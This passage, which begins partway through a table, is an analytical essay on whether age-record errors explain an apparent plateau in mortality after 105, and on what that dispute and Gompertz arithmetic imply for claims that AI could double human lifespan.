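| Recorded age | Chance of getting there if really 65 at the start | Chance if really 55 | Share of survivors with false ages | True hazard at that age | Hazard in the records |
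|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 1 in 6,800 | 1 in 23 | 3% | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 108 | 1 in 174,000 | 1 in 74 | 19% | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| 110 | 1 in 2.8 million | 1 in 200 | 59% | 1.55 | 0.96 |

The true risk of death rises by about two-thirds between ages 105 and 110, but the risk calculated from the records barely changes, so a researcher who trusted the records would see a plateau.

Newman also compared 280 populations and found that the slowdown in mortality was weaker where more births and deaths were registered. He measured the slowdown by comparing ages 90 to 95 with ages 50 to 55, so the comparison supports his general point about bad records but does not test for a plateau after 105.

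In *Plane inclinations*, a separate critique of the Italian study, Newman (2018) simulated age errors of five and ten years in both directions. Error rates below 1 in 500 produced a plateau close to the Italian one. For comparison, he noted that clinical trial data contain about one error per 1,000 entries even when staff enter everything twice.

He also tried 861 age ranges for the Gompertz line that Barbi and colleagues had fitted to ages 65 to 80. Their range gave the largest gap between the line and the plateau. With a line fitted to ages 50 to 80, error rates below 1 in 10,000 were enough to create a false plateau.

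### What the Italian checks could and could not detect

Wachter (2018), who co-wrote the Italian study, defended it in *Hypothetical errors and plateaus*. He calculated how many false ages Newman's model would require. If the risk of death kept rising along the steep line for ages 65 to 80, so few people would reach 110 that even a small number of false ages would outnumber them. At an error rate of 1 in 200, one of those Newman plotted, about 95% of the recorded 110-year-olds would really be 100. At 1 in 1,000, about 80% would be. Wachter found this implausible because the researchers had a copy of the birth registration for every Italian over 110. Officials had entered births in order in bound volumes, one for each year in each municipality, so a clerk could hardly put a birth in the wrong decade.

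The steep line is also a problem at 105, where it predicts a hazard of 0.92 but Barbi and colleagues measured 0.645. If ten-year age errors explained the difference, nearly half of the recorded 105-year-olds would have to be 95. Far fewer errors would explain the gap from Newman's line for ages 50 to 80. Wachter's reply does not answer this point well, because he objected to fitting a Gompertz line to ages above 80, where it is known to fail, and Newman's line uses only younger ages. However, the main test in Barbi and colleagues' study compares two models within the data above 105 and doesn't depend on any line fitted to younger ages.

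For the Italian study, Italy's statistical office contacted every municipality that reported a resident aged 105 or over. It required a death certificate for each person who had died and a certificate of survival for each person thought to be alive. But it collected birth certificates only for people who had reached 110, and just 88 of the 3,836 people in the study lived past that age. For the rest, the date of birth came from the death certificate or other official records. Most of the evidence for the plateau therefore comes from people whose ages received a less thorough check than the one Wachter describes.

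Checks like these can catch a miscopied date or a dead person whom relatives have left on the register, but not documents that agree with one another and are all wrong. Carrie White, an American, held a place among the world's oldest people for 24 years until researchers found in 2012 that a clerk at a mental institution had recorded her as 116 when she was 102. Every later document had copied the mistake. Science News' *Morbid doesn't want you to fall for antiaging hype*, a review of Newman's 2026 book, describes a woman named Borgoglio whose case turned out to be a scam, although researchers had validated the database that included her. Documents also can't show that their holder is the person they describe, which is the difficulty with Calment too.

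### The 2026 exchange in *Nature*

Newman returned to the subject in *Nature* in June 2026 with "How long can humans live? We simply don't know". In passages reproduced in Fight Aging!'s *The Broad Prevalence of Bad Epidemiological Data for Exceptional Human Life Expectancy*, he argues that demographers have no grounds for calling undetectable errors rare. He asks readers to imagine 100 people over 100, all with valid papers, and then to replace one with a younger sibling who has the same papers and knows enough about the family to answer questions. He also writes that at least 72% of centenarian records in Greece were cases of pension fraud, in which families had kept dead relatives registered as alive.

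The sibling example shows why no document check can be perfect, but the Greek figure is weak evidence about Italy, where the researchers asked for proof that people were alive. Errors that can't be detected individually can still show up in the totals. People whose papers overstate their age by ten years still age, so their risk of death keeps rising. In the worked example, the recorded hazard falls to about 0.77 at 112 and then climbs to 0.92 at 115. Errors could keep the hazard level over many years only if small and large ones were mixed in a particular way. Too few people live past 113 to look for this pattern with any confidence, so it's a reason to doubt that errors explain everything, but it doesn't rule that out.

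In 2018 Newman concluded that human longevity has a finite limit, but this doesn't follow from his analysis, because a death rate that keeps rising exponentially sets no maximum age. He now thinks both sides of the debate are wrong.

Dong, Milholland and Vijg of Albert Einstein College of Medicine, who wrote the 2016 paper, replied in a letter to *Nature* in July. According to Aging with Strength's *Human longevity has its limits*, they maintained that the oldest living person at any given time is probably around 115, and put the chance of anyone living past 125 at less than 0.0001%, or one in a million. The 2016 paper gave a yearly chance of less than 1 in 10,000, which is a probability of 0.0001, so the percent sign may be a mistake. Newman's criticism damages the case for a plateau more than it damages their position. If some of the highest recorded ages are exaggerated, the true maximum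 is lower than the records suggest, but the case for a plateau depends on the ages of the people whose records are hardest to check.

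## What the dispute implies for claims that AI could double lifespan

The best-known claim that artificial intelligence could double human lifespan comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Amodei expects "powerful AI", meaning millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He lists a doubling of lifespan among the likely results, and describes the whole list as guesswork.

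His figures show that he means life expectancy. It rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, he writes, so doubling it again to 150 would be "on trend". Doubling the maximum reported age at death would mean about 245. Still, a life expectancy of 150 would require the average person to live almost 30 years longer than Jeanne Calment did, which is impossible if nobody can live much past 122.

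Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, which would put the doubling between about 2031 and 2036. He repeated the claim at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, calling a doubling "not at all crazy", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. He argued there that ordinary research would double the average length of life in about 100 years, and that AI could do a century of biology in five to ten. The dispute about limits bears only on the first premise. If a century of ordinary research would not raise life expectancy to 150, doing the same research in five to ten years wouldn't either.

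His more recent predictions are about disease. In September 2026 he said AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, 2026). In a video for investors that November, he said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade (TechSpot, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer*, 2026).

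Other technology leaders have made vaguer claims that nobody could check against death rates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that "death becoming a choice" was possible, but gave no date (Thubron, 2026, *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice*). Elon Musk said in January that longevity was not a particularly hard problem, but named no age or date (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says humans are ‘pre-programmed to die’ and longevity is ‘solvable’*).

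### Would a limit rule out a doubling?

Even if human lifespan has a limit near 115 or 125, it doesn't follow that AI cannot raise life expectancy to 150. The data on extreme ages come from people whose ageing nobody has slowed, so they can't show that the limit would stay the same whatever the treatment.

*No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* (Blagosklonny, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers gave some mice rapamycin, a drug used to prevent organ rejection. About 23% of the treated mice outlived the last survivor of the untreated group. A lifespan limit estimated from the untreated mice alone might have been correct for them but wrong for the treated mice.

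Dong and colleagues saw "no scientific reason" why efforts to extend lifespan could not succeed, but they added that the possibility was "essentially constrained by the myriad of genetic variants" that determine how long a species lives. This caveat is a biological argument, and the record ages in their paper neither support nor weaken it.

The demographic data are more relevant to predictions that better treatment of individual diseases will be enough to double lifespan. Medicine improved a great deal between 1968 and 2006, yet the average age at death of people over 110 did not rise. Blagosklonny blames this on a lack of treatment. He cites a study in which 62.7% of patients over 80 with stage III lung cancer received no treatment for the cancer itself. He argues that treating centenarians as thoroughly as younger adults, with ordinary medical care, would probably be enough to break Calment's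 record of 122 years. He makes a good case that doctors undertreat very old patients, but he cites no evidence of how many years full treatment would add at 110. Even if he is right, breaking Calment's record would require a much smaller gain than raising the average lifespan to 150.

### Would the absence of a limit help?

If the risk of death levels off at 50% a year after age 105 or 110, a 110-year-old's chance of reaching 150 is just under one in a trillion. So even if a plateau means there is no fixed limit, it is weak support for the argument that 150 is within reach.

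The plateau also implies a low ceiling on life expectancy. Someone with a 50% chance of dying each year lives another 1.4 years on average. If medicine prevented every death before 110 but left the risk after that age unchanged, life expectancy would be about 111. To raise it to 150, the yearly risk after 110 would have to fall from 50% to about 2.5%, roughly the risk at age 70 today.

### How far the risk of death would have to fall

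Take the same Italian curve as in the example of false ages, with a hazard of 0.015 at 65 and a slope of 0.103. If it applies to the whole of life, life expectancy is about 78. Dividing the hazard by k at every age moves the curve to later ages by

shift = ln(k) / 0.103

Halving the risk of death at every age therefore delays it by only 6.7 years.

| Cut in the risk of death at every age | Shift of the curve | Life expectancy |
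|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.7 years | 85 |
| 90% | 22 years | 100 |
| 99% | 45 years | 123 |
| 99.96% | 75 years | 153 |

The roughly 2,300-fold cut in the last row would leave a 65-year-old with a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 150,000, lower than the risk of dying in a road accident in most countries.

These figures also show that curing the major diseases would not double life expectancy. If cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's caused three-quarters of deaths at every age, which is more than they do, curing all three would cut the risk of dying at each age to a quarter and add about 13 years to life expectancy. The gain would be no larger because the survivors would still be ageing, and their risk of dying from other causes would keep doubling about every seven years. Even if Amodei's prediction to investors came true in full, life expectancy could still be nearer 90 than 150.

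Slowing ageing itself would do much more. If ageing ran at half speed from birth, a 130-year-old would face the 1.5% yearly risk of a 65-year-old today, and life expectancy would be about 143. (It doesn't quite double because people would spend twice as long at each level of risk.)

The age at which treatment starts makes a large difference. Someone who began a half-speed treatment at 40 would live to about 105 on average. Someone who began at 65 would live to about 89, compared with 82 without it. Even a treatment that stopped the risk of death from rising after 65 would raise the average age at death only to about 132. For people already 65 to live to 150 on average, medicine would have to reverse some of the ageing that has already happened.

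Amodei suggests that a lifespan of 150 might lead to "escape velocity", where treatments improve fast enough that most people now alive could live as long as they want. He adds that there is no guarantee this is biologically possible. On the Italian curve, a person's risk of death rises by about 11% with each year of age, so treatments would have to cut the risk at every age by about 10% a year to keep that person's risk steady. Amodei says cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. If death rates from every cause fell at that pace, the age at which people face a given risk of death would rise by about ten weeks a year.

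### Is a second doubling "on trend"?

Continuing the 20th-century trend would not necessarily double lifespan. Life expectancy rose by about 35 years over the century, to about 75, and another 35 years would bring it to 110. It would reach 150 only if the trend is a doubling each century, and a single doubling is weak evidence of that.

Most of the past gain also came from preventing early deaths, which can add little more. If a quarter of babies die in infancy and everyone else lives to 70 on average, life expectancy is about 53. Saving all the babies raises it to 70, although adults live no longer than before. Dong and colleagues note that falling death rates early in life account for many of the historical gains. On the curve above, preventing every death before 65 would raise life expectancy by only about four years. The maximum age at death has risen much less than the average. In Sweden,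 it rose by only about seven years between the 1860s and the 1990s.

Amodei accepts that slowing ageing would take different methods from preventing childhood deaths, but argues that smooth trends are often the sum of very different advances, and that science would probably find a way to continue the rise in life expectancy. Some fields do progress this way, but preventing a death in infancy adds seventy or eighty years to a life, while preventing one at 85 adds only a few, so each further year of life expectancy now takes far more medical progress than it did in 1900. To continue the trend, researchers would need a treatment that greatly slows human ageing, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

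### Whether treatment could slow human ageing

Musk argues that such a treatment should be easy to find. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported him as saying that people are "pre-programmed to die" and that, since nobody has an old left arm and a young right arm, the clock that keeps the body in step "must be incredibly obvious". Most biologists reject this account. Dong and colleagues call the idea that evolution programmed ageing to cause death "all but discredited". They see the limit as an accidental by-product of genetic programmes for growth and reproduction.

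Natural selection acts weakly on anything that happens late in life. In the wild, few animals survive long enough for a gene that harms them in old age to matter, so many such genes accumulate, and some spread because they are useful in youth. If ageing therefore has many partly separate causes, a patient given a drug that fixes one of them would die from the others not much later. This is the best argument against a quick doubling, but it doesn't rule out a doubling altogether. AI might help most with this kind of problem, where researchers have to adjust many interacting genes at once without causing side effects.

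Blagosklonny thinks a few drugs could lengthen life considerably. He argues that people die of age-related diseases and never of old age itself, so a treatment that delays all those diseases must lengthen life. In one mouse experiment he cites, rapamycin raised maximum lifespan by 12.4%, with a smaller gain in the mean. The slope of the Gompertz curve, which describes how fast the risk of death rises with age, was 1.8 times lower in the treated mice. A slope that much lower would by itself have lengthened their lives by far more than 12%, so the fitted curve must also have started from a higher risk. In another experiment, gray mouse lemurs that ate 30% fewer calories reached a maximum of 13.8 years, compared with 11.3 for the others, a gain of 22%. This is his most relevant evidence because lemurs are primates.

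Amodei cites drugs that increase the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. Even if people gained as much, a life expectancy of 80 would rise to between 100 and 120. They would probably gain less, because the effects tend to be smaller in more complex animals. Changing a single gene can double the lifespan of a nematode worm, but comparable changes extend lifespan much less in flies and mice.

He also argues that because some turtles live 200 years, humans are "manifestly not at some theoretical upper limit". Turtles show that no general law stops vertebrates from living that long. But they differ from humans in metabolism, growth and many other ways, and copying their longevity might require changing much of human biology.

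Blagosklonny calls it incoherent to expect healthier old age without much longer life, because people whose diseases come later must also die later. He quotes Jay Olshansky, whose group in 1990 put the ceiling on life expectancy at 85, as welcoming a shorter period of illness "but only a marginal further increase in life expectancy". Blagosklonny is right that delaying disease would lengthen life, but this doesn't settle by how much. He also acknowledged in 2021 that medicine had not yet put anti-ageing treatments into use in humans, so the case for a large effect still rests on evidence from animals.

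### How soon anyone could tell

Nobody can turn 150 by the 2030s, because Ethel Caterham, the oldest living person, would not reach that age until August 2059. Life expectancy, however, would start to rise as soon as death rates fell. Amodei concedes in a footnote that researchers might double lifespan within his timeframe of five to ten years but not yet be able to know that they had.

The medical experts TechSpot quoted in November 2026 were responding to Amodei's predictions about disease. Some accepted that AI could help a great deal, but they ruled out complete cures for cancer and Alzheimer's within ten years because trials take so long. Amodei had argued in his essay that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, and said that regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months. A vaccine trial can count infections within weeks, but ageing takes decades, so he thinks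 the most important need may be reliable biomarkers of ageing, measurements that would show quickly whether a treatment was working. Researchers would first have to count deaths to show that improving the biomarker also lowers the risk of death.

Computer simulation doesn't yet offer a way around this. FoundMyFitness' *Why AI Could Add Decades to Your Lifespan*, an episode guide sympathetic to the idea, says that consumers cannot yet get a validated "digital twin", a model that reliably simulates how one person ages or responds to a drug. It adds that such simulations would still need testing in people.

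But a trial that counts deaths could take five years. If 10,000 people aged 65 took a drug that halved the speed of ageing and another 10,000 took a placebo, then on the Italian curve about 820 people in the treated group and 930 in the placebo group would die within five years. A trial of that size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A positive result would be strong evidence that the drug slowed ageing in people's late sixties, but researchers would have to follow the same people for decades to learn whether the effect lasted past 100.
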